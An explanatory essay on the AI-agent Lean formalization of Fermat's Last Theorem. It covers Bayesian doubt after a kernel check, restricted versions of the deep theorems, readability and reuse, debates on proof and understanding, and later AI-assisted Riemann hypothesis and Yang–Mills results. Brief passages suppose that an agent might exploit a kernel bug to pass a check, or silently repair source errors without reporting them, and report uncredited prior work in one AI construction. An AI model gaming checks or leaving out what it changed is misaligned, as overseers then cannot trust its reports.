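Buzzard's worries about the Langlands program do not extend to Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote on Xena that the Lean proof mathematically "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 percent sure of the proof, and as far as he can tell, the formalization follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. A short calculation shows how much this judgment depends on his initial confidence.

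### How much doubt a successful check removes

Let d be the probability, before the check, that the argument is wrong beyond repair. Let e be the probability that the checks would accept it even so, for instance because of a kernel bug. If a correct argument always passes, Bayes' rule gives the doubt that remains after a pass:

d · e / (d · e + 1 − d)

For Buzzard, d is 0.001. Nobody has measured e, so take 1 percent purely as an illustration. The remaining doubt is then 0.00001 / 0.99901, or about 0.001 percent. For a new claim that is as likely to be wrong as right, d is 0.5 and the remaining doubt is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1 percent. Other values of e give these results:

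| Chance of accepting a bad proof (e) | Doubt left if it was 0.1% | Doubt left if it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

With e at 1 percent, the check cuts the odds that the argument is wrong by a factor of 100 in both cases, so it is equally strong evidence for the old theorem and the new claim. In practice, it matters much more for the new claim. Nobody would hesitate to use a theorem because of a 0.1 percent doubt, but reducing the doubt from 50 percent to 1 percent can decide whether anyone builds on a result. If most number theorists are 100 percent sure, as Buzzard says, then for them d is zero and no check can change it.

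The calculation generously assumes that every correct argument passes. Some don't, because whoever formalizes them may run out of time or skill. If only half passed, the remaining doubts would roughly double, to 0.002 and 2 percent. The calculation also uses the same e in both columns, but e is probably higher for an open conjecture, because an agent that can't find a real proof is more likely to end up exploiting a bug. Rerunning the same kernel on the same files doesn't justify applying the formula again, because a bug that let a bad proof through once will do so every time.

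Buzzard's 99.9 percent refers to the proof in the literature, but Lean checked the formal proof. If Claude had silently repaired a mistake in Wiles's paper, Lean would still have accepted the formal proof, and the paper would still be wrong. The figure of 0.001 percent is therefore best read as doubt about the theorem, not about Wiles's paper.

### What Lean checked that the referees did not

The referees of 1993 and 1994 took the theorems of Mazur, Langlands, Tunnell and Ribet on trust. The Lean proof includes proofs of everything it uses from those theorems. Claude also had to formalize a good deal of mathematics that Mathlib lacked, including Hecke algebras, modular curves and the Galois representations attached to modular forms.

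This matters more than the reputation of those theorems might suggest, because small doubts add up. If an argument relies on twenty earlier results, each independently 99.99 percent certain, the chance that at least one is wrong is 0.2 percent, which is twice Buzzard's doubt about the whole proof. Few people could have reduced that figure by reading the earlier work themselves, since the cited theorems belong to several specialties.

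Another gain is that every hypothesis appears in the statement of the theorem that needs it. On the seventh day of the run, Claude was planning the proof of a statement about Galois representations and worked out why it included an assumption called `hp2`, that the prime p is not 2. The proof starts from the traces of certain 2×2 matrices and has to recover their determinants. For a 2×2 matrix A,

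det A = ((tr A)² − tr(A²)) / 2,

and modulo 2 one cannot divide by 2. In a paper, the author might write "p is odd throughout" on the first page and rely on readers to remember it forty pages later. In Lean, anyone who applies the theorem has to supply a proof that p is not 2.

Anyone with the hardware can also repeat the check. Buzzard first tried to compile the code on his own machine, which soon ran out of memory. In a later post on Xena, he says he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company then lent him a machine that could compile it. Any university department can afford to rent such a machine for a day. Repeating Katz's work from the summer of 1993 would take another expert two months, and that expert might be persuaded by the same plausible step.

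### No reported errors in the 1995 literature

Neither Anthropic nor Buzzard has reported a mathematical error in the 1995 papers, in the exposition that Claude followed or in the older theorems. The false statements found during the run came from the agents' own drafts.

In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had an AI agent compare selected parts of the cited papers with the Lean source. A second agent then checked the first one's report for false mismatches and overlooked declarations. Several differences remained, but none established an error in either the papers or the Lean code.

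This is weaker evidence than a clean report from a careful reader would be. Asher's agents looked only at selected passages. Claude's agents were trying to finish a proof, and an agent that finds a misprint or a missing hypothesis in its source can write the correct lemma and continue without reporting the problem. Axiom's team counted the places where its formal classification of finite simple groups had to depart from the published record. Anthropic's account of the Fermat run contains no such count, so small errors in the 1995 literature may have gone unrecorded.

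### Restricted versions of the deep theorems

The Lean proof establishes Fermat's Last Theorem by an argument similar to Wiles's, but it does not verify the 1995 papers sentence by sentence. Claude followed the version by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, which Anthropic describes as a simplified form of Wiles's proof. A mistake in a passage of the 1995 papers that this version replaced or left out would not have affected the formalization.

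Claude proved only restricted versions of the results it calls "Ribet", "Wiles", "Mazur" and "Langlands–Tunnell", which is why it puts the names in quotation marks in its own assessment of the work, published by Anthropic. Mazur's torsion theorem, for example, lists every possible group of rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers, but the Lean proof needs only enough of his work to show that no Frey curve has a rational point of prime order 17 or more.

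An episode from the fourth day shows how much work such restrictions can save. Another agent had estimated that a certain lemma would take days. It said, roughly, that for a semistable elliptic curve there is always some prime q, other than p, at which the p-division points show bad reduction. Claude noticed that proving this for all semistable curves requires Ribet's level lowering, which the project had rated at months. For the Frey curve a short calculation is enough. The p-division points show bad reduction at q when p does not divide the exponent of q in the curve's discriminant, and the discriminant in question is

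2⁻⁸(abc)²ᵖ.

For an odd prime q, the exponent is a multiple of 2p, so p divides it. For q = 2, the exponent is 8 less than a multiple of 2p, which an odd prime p cannot divide, so the prime 2 always works.

Definitions can be restricted too. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor call an elliptic curve modular if it satisfies any of several equivalent geometric conditions, such as the existence of a nonconstant map, defined over the rational numbers, from a modular curve onto the elliptic curve. Asher points out that the Lean definition instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match the numbers of solutions modulo all but finitely many primes. That is enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but number theorists also use the geometric map, for instance to construct rational points on elliptic curves. Deriving the map from the Lean definition requires a further theorem connecting the two descriptions,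 and Asher did not find one when auditing the code.

The same applies one step later, where the argument needs the Frey curve's mod p representation to come from a modular form. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor express this as an isomorphism of representations. In Lean it is a list of congruences between the form's coefficients and the curve's solution counts. The Lean definition covers only Frey curves, so these files don't provide a version of Ribet's theorem that applies to other curves.

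### Why the small exponents need a different proof

The new argument in the Lean proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, a limit that comes from Mazur's part. If the Frey curve's mod p representation were reducible, then the curve, or a quotient of it, would have a rational point of order p. Mazur's method rules this out using a modular curve with two special points, its cusps. The difference between the cusps defines an element of a certain group, and the order of this element is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms. A rational point of order p would imply that the element is zero, which is a contradiction only if its order is greater than 1.

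| p | (p − 1)/12 | Order of the element |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 4/3 | 4 |
| 19 | 3/2 | 3 |

The method works for 11 but not for 5, 7 or 13. It also works for every prime p from 17 on, because (p − 1)/12 is then greater than 1, and so is its numerator.

For the exponents below 17, the Lean proof uses an earlier formalization of Kummer's theorem by Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck and colleagues, published in 2025 as *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. Kummer's approach begins with the factorization

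aᵖ + bᵖ = (a + b)(a + ζb)(a + ζ²b) … (a + ζᵖ⁻¹b),

where ζ is a complex number other than 1 whose pth power is 1. If numbers built from ζ factored uniquely into primes, one could argue almost as with whole numbers. This is what Lamé had wrongly assumed in 1847. Kummer showed that for regular primes the failure does no harm.

He also found a test for regularity. A prime p ≥ 5 is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers B₂, B₄, …, up to Bₚ₋₃. The first five of these numbers are 1/6, −1/30, 1/42, −1/30 and 5/66, with numerators 1, −1, 1, −1 and 5. The test for p = 13 uses all five numerators, and 13 divides none of them. The primes 5, 7 and 11 need fewer checks and also pass, and 3 is regular too. The first irregular prime is 37, so both methods cover the primes from 17 to 31, and together they leave no gap.

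Neither of the 1995 papers proves the theorem for small exponents. Wiles could cite earlier proofs of those cases, just as he cited Mazur. Machine-checking the whole theorem has therefore meant checking a nineteenth-century proof along with the modern one.

### A proof that is hard to read and hard to reuse

The Lean proof's 60,474 files contain 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 helper lemmas. A person who spent ten seconds on each line and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than fourteen years to read the proof, even without the boilerplate.

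The files would also be hard to read. Anthropic published them without comments, because the agents' notes had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Many helper lemmas have machine-generated names. Over 900 files in the Lean proof are longer than 1,500 lines, a limit that Mathlib sets for its own files and exceeds in only two. According to Claude's assessment, roughly 40 percent of the more than half a million theorem statements are exact duplicates of statements in other files.

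None of this makes the theorem less certain, because the kernel checks every copy, but it does make the proof harder to maintain. Improving a lemma in a library improves it for everyone who uses it, whereas here the same change might have to be made in hundreds of files. Later versions of Lean will presumably cause as much trouble as the move to 4.33 did. Someone who only wants to verify the theorem can keep the old version of Lean, or export the finished terms and check them with a newer kernel. Neither option helps a mathematician who wants to use part of the proof alongside next year's Mathlib.

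Mathlib could not accept the files in their current form. Claude lists several Mathlib rules that they break, and quotes the project's description of itself as "not meant for upstreaming as it stands". Mathlib's maintainers also prefer each theorem to be proved once, in general form, while the Lean proof has many special cases. Even if someone fixed these problems, people would still have to review the code. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had around 3,000 open contributions in September, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Buzzard, one of the maintainers, says that the library does not currently accept reviews by AI and that reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor.

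Buzzard sounds more optimistic in the comment he gave Anthropic, where he says such formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". The two views are compatible. He was impressed that the agents built geometry on algebra and number theory on both, and that the lower layers were sound enough to support the later work. That is an achievement, because a slightly wrong definition can make everything that depends on it unprovable. But the layers were built on by agents, which don't need comments or sensible names as much as human readers do. Claude suggests that mathematicians could develop the missing machinery for Mathlib afresh, using Claude's files as a worked reference.

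Lean has confirmed that the argument is valid. The project's remark that the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics" is accurate in the sense that no mathematician has gone through it to judge whether the definitions are well chosen, whether a shorter route was available or what a reader could learn from it.

### Proof as certainty and proof as understanding

How much these omissions matter depends on what proofs are for, and people disagreed about that long before Lean existed. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against mechanical verification in a well-known paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and find errors along the way. Formal verifications of computer programs, they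 argued, are too long and boring to get any of this attention. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line verification.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted the fate of the Lean proof quite well. Hardly anyone will read it through, and nobody will present its lemmas in a seminar. An unread verification can still give reason to believe the theorem, because people can read the statement and the source code of a kernel, and compare the results from several kernels. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were mainly concerned with software, where the description of what a program should do may be as long and confusing as the program. Their objection applies more strongly to the formal classification of finite simple groups, which has thousands of lines of definitions, than to Fermat's Last Theorem,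 which can be stated in one line.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

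Thurston also used Wiles's proof as an example. He wrote that experts quickly came to believe it was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The gap was still open when he wrote this. He was right about the strategy, which survived. The experts had recognized from the ideas that the approach was promising, but they had not seen that one construction would fail, and it took more than a year to get around the missing bound.

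The number theorist Michael Harris applied similar reasoning to formalization in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced* (2019). He describes ten mathematicians who met in Princeton in 2016 and extended the link between elliptic curves and modular forms to a new setting. Each had learned Wiles's proof by a different route. If they had been asked to write it out as a sequence of deductions, they would have produced ten different texts, and each of them would have called the result Wiles's proof. Harris sees the published paper as the start of "an open-ended dialogue" and objects to the idea that it approximates one ideal formal proof. He quotes Michael Atiyah's view that a proof is "an ultimate check" but not the primary thing.

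By this standard the Lean proof is an eleventh version, and number theorists would probably recognize it as Wiles's. Harris is right that the kernel cannot identify whose proof it is, since it would also have accepted an entirely unrelated one. But his argument shows only that checking is not the main purpose of a proof, not that it is unnecessary. The ten mathematicians could extend Wiles's method only because it was correct.

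In *Reliability of Mathematical Inference* (2021), Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, defends the usual account, on which an informal proof is correct if a corresponding formal derivation exists. The difficulty is explaining how people could reliably meet that standard. If a proof has 10,000 steps and a mathematician gets each one right with probability 99.99 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is only about 37 percent. Avigad answers that mathematicians divide proofs into parts with clear interfaces, use abstractions that hide irrelevant detail, and approach the same fact in several ways, instead of working through one long chain of independent steps. This makes many slips easy to notice and repair.

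On this view, the habits that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described are how mathematicians meet the formal standard, so there is no need to choose between them. The Lean proof supports Avigad. Number theorists had in effect been claiming since 1995 that a formal derivation existed, and Claude produced one starting from their exposition. This should have been much harder if the informal argument had been only loosely connected to a formal proof.

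Thurston's question is still open, and the way Claude worked makes it more pressing. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Scholze came to understand his own argument better because people had to think it through to formalize it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, AI agents did that thinking, and little of it reached human readers.

One example is the step in the Taylor–Wiles argument that finds enough auxiliary primes, which requires knowing that a certain cohomology group is zero. On the fifth day Claude tried to remember why the prime 5 needs special care here. It does because a closely related cohomology group, for the 2×2 matrices modulo 5 with determinant 1, is not zero. The group in the proof differs from that one by a "twist", which makes it zero unless the matrices of the representation, up to scaling, form a group with a cyclic quotient of order 4. In the case that could cause trouble, they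 form either the group of all permutations of five objects or the group of even permutations. Neither has such a quotient, so the argument also works for 5.

A good lecturer would spend several minutes on the delicate case of 5. It appears in the excerpts from Claude's reasoning that Anthropic chose to publish, but the Lean files have no comments, so a student who reads them can confirm that the step is valid for 5 without learning that the case is delicate.

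When the agents finished proving that the Frey curve's mod p representation is irreducible, every step had a machine-checked proof, but nobody, including the agents, had yet described the argument as a whole. About five hours later, a remark by a human reviewer led Claude to reread the statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof followed. It was his 1977 argument about points of finite order, rather than the 1978 one about isogenies that Claude believed people usually cite here.

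Anthropic writes that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand, and it released a written walk-through with the code.

### What the Imperial project still has to do

According to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, settling the theorem "isn't the point" of Buzzard's own project. The Lean proof goes further in one respect than his project, which for now assumes, among other things, Mazur's torsion theorem and cyclic base change, a method for transferring automorphic representations from one number system to a larger one.

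In other respects he still has most of the work to do. The project is working towards a general modularity lifting theorem, which people could apply to many problems besides Fermat's. Its contributors submit changes for others to review, and they move the general parts into Mathlib as they go. The definitions they add there should stay usable as Lean and Mathlib change, because Mathlib's maintainers update the whole library together.

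On Xena, Buzzard says that perhaps the most important part of what he promised was a document for exploring the modern proof. Anthropic gave him web pages for browsing the Lean proof, and he finds them easier to use than opening the huge project in Lean. But the pages present the classical proof, and he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to write a guide to the modern one.

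## Why formalizing a known proof differs from finding a new one

Buzzard's project and Claude's run both started from a theorem that number theorists already accepted and a published proof of it. When Wiles began in 1986, he did not know whether every semistable curve was modular, and he had no published proof to follow.

When an agent cannot prove a lemma while formalizing an accepted proof, usually someone has stated the lemma wrongly in Lean, or the library or the source leaves something out. Claude's agents had no reason to look for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, because it had already been proved. On an open problem, looking for one can be sensible, because the conjecture may be false.

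Anthropic's log of the run contains a typical case. On the third day Claude planned to prove a statement about modular functions using a supposed fact, that the coefficients in their series expansions have bounded denominators. Another agent objected, and Claude confirmed the objection with the function 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard modular function whose expansion begins with 1/q. Ignoring the later terms of j, the expansion is

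1/(p/q + 1) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

and the powers of p in the denominators grow without limit. Claude dropped the planned proof but noted that the statement might still be true. The setback cost some time, but it cast no doubt on Fermat's Last Theorem.

A failed attempt at an open problem can teach more than formalizing a known proof. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers recalls one such attempt in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), his reply to a declaration about AI. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, beginning with the claim that the difference of two successive cubes is never a cube. These differences are 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, and the differences between them are 6, 12, 18, which increase by 6 each time. Gowers did not prove the theorem, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences of the nth powers eventually gives the constant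 n!. Wiles's failed Euler system was similarly productive, because it left specialists a problem that occupied them for three decades.

Success is also easier to define for a formalization. Anthropic's team fixed a one-line goal before the run, and a program can decide whether a file meets it. Someone with a new proof also has to find out whether the result is new, who deserves credit for earlier steps, and which ideas others could use.

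### What Claude started with and what it had to supply

Claude had the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, the Mathlib library, and two earlier projects from which it adapted 106 files. People occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes two remarks by Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set out to test Claude on the theorem. Peng said that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and also asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The Jacobian of a curve is a group built from the curve's points, and both Mazur and Ribet work with the Jacobians of modular curves. In the first remark, Peng told the agents which missing object to build first, but not how to build it.

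An exposition for number theorists uses such objects without defining them. Besides Jacobians, Claude had to define Néron models, which give the best possible reduction of an elliptic curve or a Jacobian modulo every prime. It also needed finite flat group schemes, which describe how division points behave modulo p.

The agents also had to word about 30,000 statements and judge whether they were true. On the second day Claude reviewed the part of Mazur's theorem that rules out rational points of order 19. An elliptic curve with such a point would give a rational point on one particular curve,

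y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15.

Claude listed three rational points on the curve: the point at infinity, (5, 9) and (5, −10). For the second point the left side is 81 + 9 = 90 and the right side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, and the third works the same way. Claude relied on the published work of John Cremona, who has tabulated elliptic curves, for the fact that there are no others. That work was enough for Claude to decide that the statement was worth proving, though the Lean proof still had to establish it. On an open problem, often nobody has published the crucial facts.

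### The failed first attempts and the shared graph

Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory where Peng and his colleagues built the Prove2Me platform. Some of what the agents wrote was still usable and makes up about 7 percent of the final proof without boilerplate, or roughly 700,000 lines.

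Chen and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to divide up such a project in the obvious way, by writing the whole argument in ordinary Lean files, leaving a `sorry` at each gap and letting the agents fill them in. Whenever an agent changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents who edit the same files also interfere with each other's work, and someone has to merge their changes, which holds up the project.

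Prove2Me's separate cards avoid this. They form a graph in which each theorem points to the theorems its proof imports. An agent does not need to remember what happened two days earlier, because the graph shows which statements are still open. Anthropic found this particularly helpful because the agents' memory gets worse over a long run.

A shared graph also spreads mistakes, because a proof that relies on a false statement can never be completed. When agents on the platform formalized Huang's theorem about cubes in an earlier project, one agent built its argument on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

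The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in the Fermat run, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, so less than 3 percent went unused. They wasted much more work on the helper lemmas inside individual proofs, many of which they proved more than once. This is probably because agents could search the platform for existing theorems by their descriptions in ordinary language, but helper lemmas have no searchable entries of their own.

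DAPLab calls the result evidence that agents' working environment matters "as much as the models themselves". The failed attempts make this plausible, but they do not measure the environment's effect against that of the models. Chen and colleagues are more careful about their own earlier projects, saying that their data cannot separate the effect of newer models from that of the new platform because the two were introduced together.

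The successful run used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, or around 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Smaller theorems took far less computation. Agents run by Anthropic researchers on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

### A blocked step and a disagreement with Ribet

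Even with a published argument to follow, Claude sometimes had to work out a step itself. Early on the fifth day, it was working on a part of Mazur's argument that considers a modular curve modulo p, where the curve consists of two lines that meet at finitely many points, called supersingular points. Claude needed to classify the line bundles on this curve. A line bundle attaches a one-dimensional space to every point, much as a cylinder or a Möbius strip attaches a line segment to every point of a circle.

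Claude first tried to argue with sheaves, which describe a bundle by its behaviour on overlapping pieces of the curve. This would have been easy if the bundle were trivial on each piece, but Claude realized that it could not assume this. It then found an algebraic route, known as Milnor patching:

1. Remove a point from each line, so that the functions on what remains are polynomials. Suppose the point aᵢ on the first line meets the point bᵢ on the second, for i = 1, …, s. A function on the two lines together is a pair of polynomials f and g with f(aᵢ) = g(bᵢ) for every i.
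2. On a single line without that point, every line bundle is trivial. A bundle on both lines can therefore be non-trivial only in the way its two halves fit together at the meeting points. By a theorem of John Milnor, s nonzero numbers λᵢ describe this completely.
3. The bundle then corresponds to the pairs of polynomials with f(aᵢ) = λᵢ · g(bᵢ).

If all the λᵢ are equal, one can absorb the common factor into g, and the bundle is trivial. With two meeting points, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 give a nontrivial bundle. Claude recognized the pairs in step 3 as a module it had already constructed, which turned a question about geometry into one about lists of numbers. Milnor's theorem is standard algebra and Claude discovered nothing new here, but it had to see that the theorem applied.

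That morning the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it at about 9:40 pm the same day. Another agent had estimated that a different step would take "weeks". Claude finished it on the tenth day in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of its own earlier proofs already contained the hard part in another form. Estimates for open problems can be wrong by much more, because nobody knows whether a proof exists.

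On the eighth day, a published result helped Claude find one of its own errors. Claude had calculated that a certain symmetry of the modular curve fixes every supersingular point. But a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper implies that the symmetry moves these points the same way the Frobenius map does, by raising their coordinates to the pth power. Claude redid the calculation and found that it had missed a Frobenius twist. Without Ribet's paper, Claude might not have noticed the mistake until a later proof failed.

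### Formalizing alongside discovery

A new theorem often has no published answer to compare with, so Claude has had to check such work in other ways. Earlier in August 2026, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the function's zeros in a certain strip of the complex plane lie on the strip's central line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of them do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent.

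Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself, not to look for a new bound. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner prompted it to try again, and this time it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found the new bound by combining earlier work by several mathematicians.

In Claude's proof, zeros on the line contribute positive directions to a quadratic form, and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Claude then uses an inequality that relates the rank of the form to averages one can calculate. A simple inequality of this kind says that if a symmetric matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ with a positive sum, then

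number of positive eigenvalues ≥ (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

For the eigenvalues 2, 1, 1 and −1, the right side of the inequality is 9/7, so at least two must be positive, and in fact three are. Applying the inequality requires only the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares.

Claude's subagents ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check whether someone had already proved it. The agents formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem didn't need to do that.

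Anthropic mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman then studied the argument and its relation to earlier work. Outside experts Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined the paper at short notice. Meanwhile, Claude and another Anthropic staff member worked on a Lean version, which passes the comparator. The paper lists Claude as its author, responsible for the argument and its verification, and Furman and Alpöge as responsible for communicating the result.

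Here the formal proof and the human reading supported each other from the start. Anthropic also reports that partly finished Lean proofs seem to help Claude during the search, because it can test hypotheses with them, much as it would with a numerical simulation.

The zeta result took 31 million output tokens, about 1/200 of the number used in the Fermat run. That ratio doesn't measure how much easier the zeta result was, because Claude could cite the papers it combined, whereas in the Fermat run it had to prove everything it needed that Mathlib lacked.

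### A verdict before an explanation

Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind the new bound to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude by another method. He had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

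The first checks took hours. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC that day, that Lean's kernel had accepted every one of them by about 18:17, and that nanoda accepted the exported proof at 19:05. The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint certification, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

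Referees checked Wiles's proof in 1993 and 1994. Nobody had refereed the new proof, so the case for its correctness rested on the kernels alone. Ruling out a kernel bug therefore mattered more than it did for Fermat's Last Theorem, where there was much less doubt to remove. Sutherland's build used Lean 4.33.1, which is older than the release that fixed September's soundness bugs, and nanoda had shared one of those bugs. For this reason the communities also used two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each of which has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem.

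Once the kernels had accepted the proof, people began trying to work out how it goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, divides it into three stages. Roughly, they are:

1. A weighted sum over primes stays below x to the power ½ + 9ε, for any small ε, throughout certain long ranges of x. This is the hard part. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which carry automorphic forms from one group to another.
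2. A zero to the right of the central line would make the sum too large somewhere in these ranges, so there is none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to its left either.

The first stage still has no complete account for human readers. Rubinstein's working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, but it does not prove any of the thirteen outright, and the missing proofs are in the Lean files.

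Experts understood Wiles's strategy within hours of his last Cambridge lecture, but learned only months later that one step did not work. In November 2026, mathematicians knew within a day that every step of Alpöge's proof worked, though few, if any, could explain the strategy in detail.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for reading. Six kernels accepted the shorter edition when Rubinstein checked it. He had to run the comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The rewrite shortened the proof more than 200-fold in five days, so the length of an AI-written formal proof is a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains. The 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem could probably shrink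 a lot too.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis became public, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) explains that Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and had given extensive feedback, which Masullo was working into the text. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before any announcement. Vakil instead posted the current draft and asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps. The proof was "looking good" but had no verdict yet, though Conrad could already discuss its ideas with Masullo.

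A new proof can also give other people a method, which a formalization of an old one rarely does. Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) appeared nine days after Alpöge's announcement and extends his argument to larger number systems, such as the numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational. Its Lean code assumes three published theorems, much as Wiles's referees assumed the results of Langlands and Tunnell. The extension shows that the method can be reused, but it is weaker evidence that people have understood the method than the 1995 simplifications by Faltings and Lenstra were, because Axiom Math is a company that works with AI agents.

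### What reviewers of a new result still have to do

A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Such theories describe the forces between elementary particles, and for decades nobody could show that they are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the hard question for such a problem is whether the theorem is the one announced, since a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid.

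Douglas and colleagues spent early November comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean proof with the informal account. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that its construction was Yang–Mills theory. As a crude example, if the formal statement were only that some quantum field theory exists, one could prove it with a theory of particles that never interact. The committee formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, so checking its formal statement did not require such a committee.

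The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. A kernel cannot detect this, because the check gives the same result whether an agent invented a step or took it from someone's paper. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the attribution was never in doubt, because the argument had been credited to its authors for three decades.

Reviews of this kind take time, and critics objected that the committee was withholding the proof in the meantime. On 25 November the committee released all the material it still held and marked each item as unassessed, although it still believed that a short, fixed delay was useful.

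### Solved problems and understanding

On 11 September 2026, a week after Anthropic published the Lean proof, Tao (2026) released a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Scholze and Deligne, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that AI companies will mass-produce true-or-false answers without any of this. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or cited the earlier work.

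The Yang–Mills case supports the complaint about credit, and Alpöge's release, which came without a written proof, fits the description of a rushed announcement. These criticisms apply less obviously to the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already spent thirty years discussing the ideas and writing textbooks about them, and Anthropic could not take a solution away from anyone. The company itself writes that "the verification" is the new part. But Peng began the work to see how far Claude could get, so the theorem also served as a benchmark.

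Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, gave one reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding, and even of a valid proof, has changed before. His examples include computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, which no single person can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, which he doesn't necessarily see as a fault. The classification is an awkward example, however, because mathematicians had relied on it for decades without noticing the false assertion that Axiom's agents found.

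Anthropic makes a more practical argument for formal checks, which is that they may be "the only feasible way" for mathematicians to keep up with AI-written proofs. According to Xena, a single release by OpenAI in October 2026 contained 722 mathematics papers. One referee spending a month on each, half the time Katz gave to his part of Wiles's manuscript, would need sixty years.

About 45 percent of those papers came with Lean code. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a kernel reliably catches. But the code is useful only if someone tests it, and often nobody had yet systematically confirmed that it compiles and proves the paper's stated theorem.

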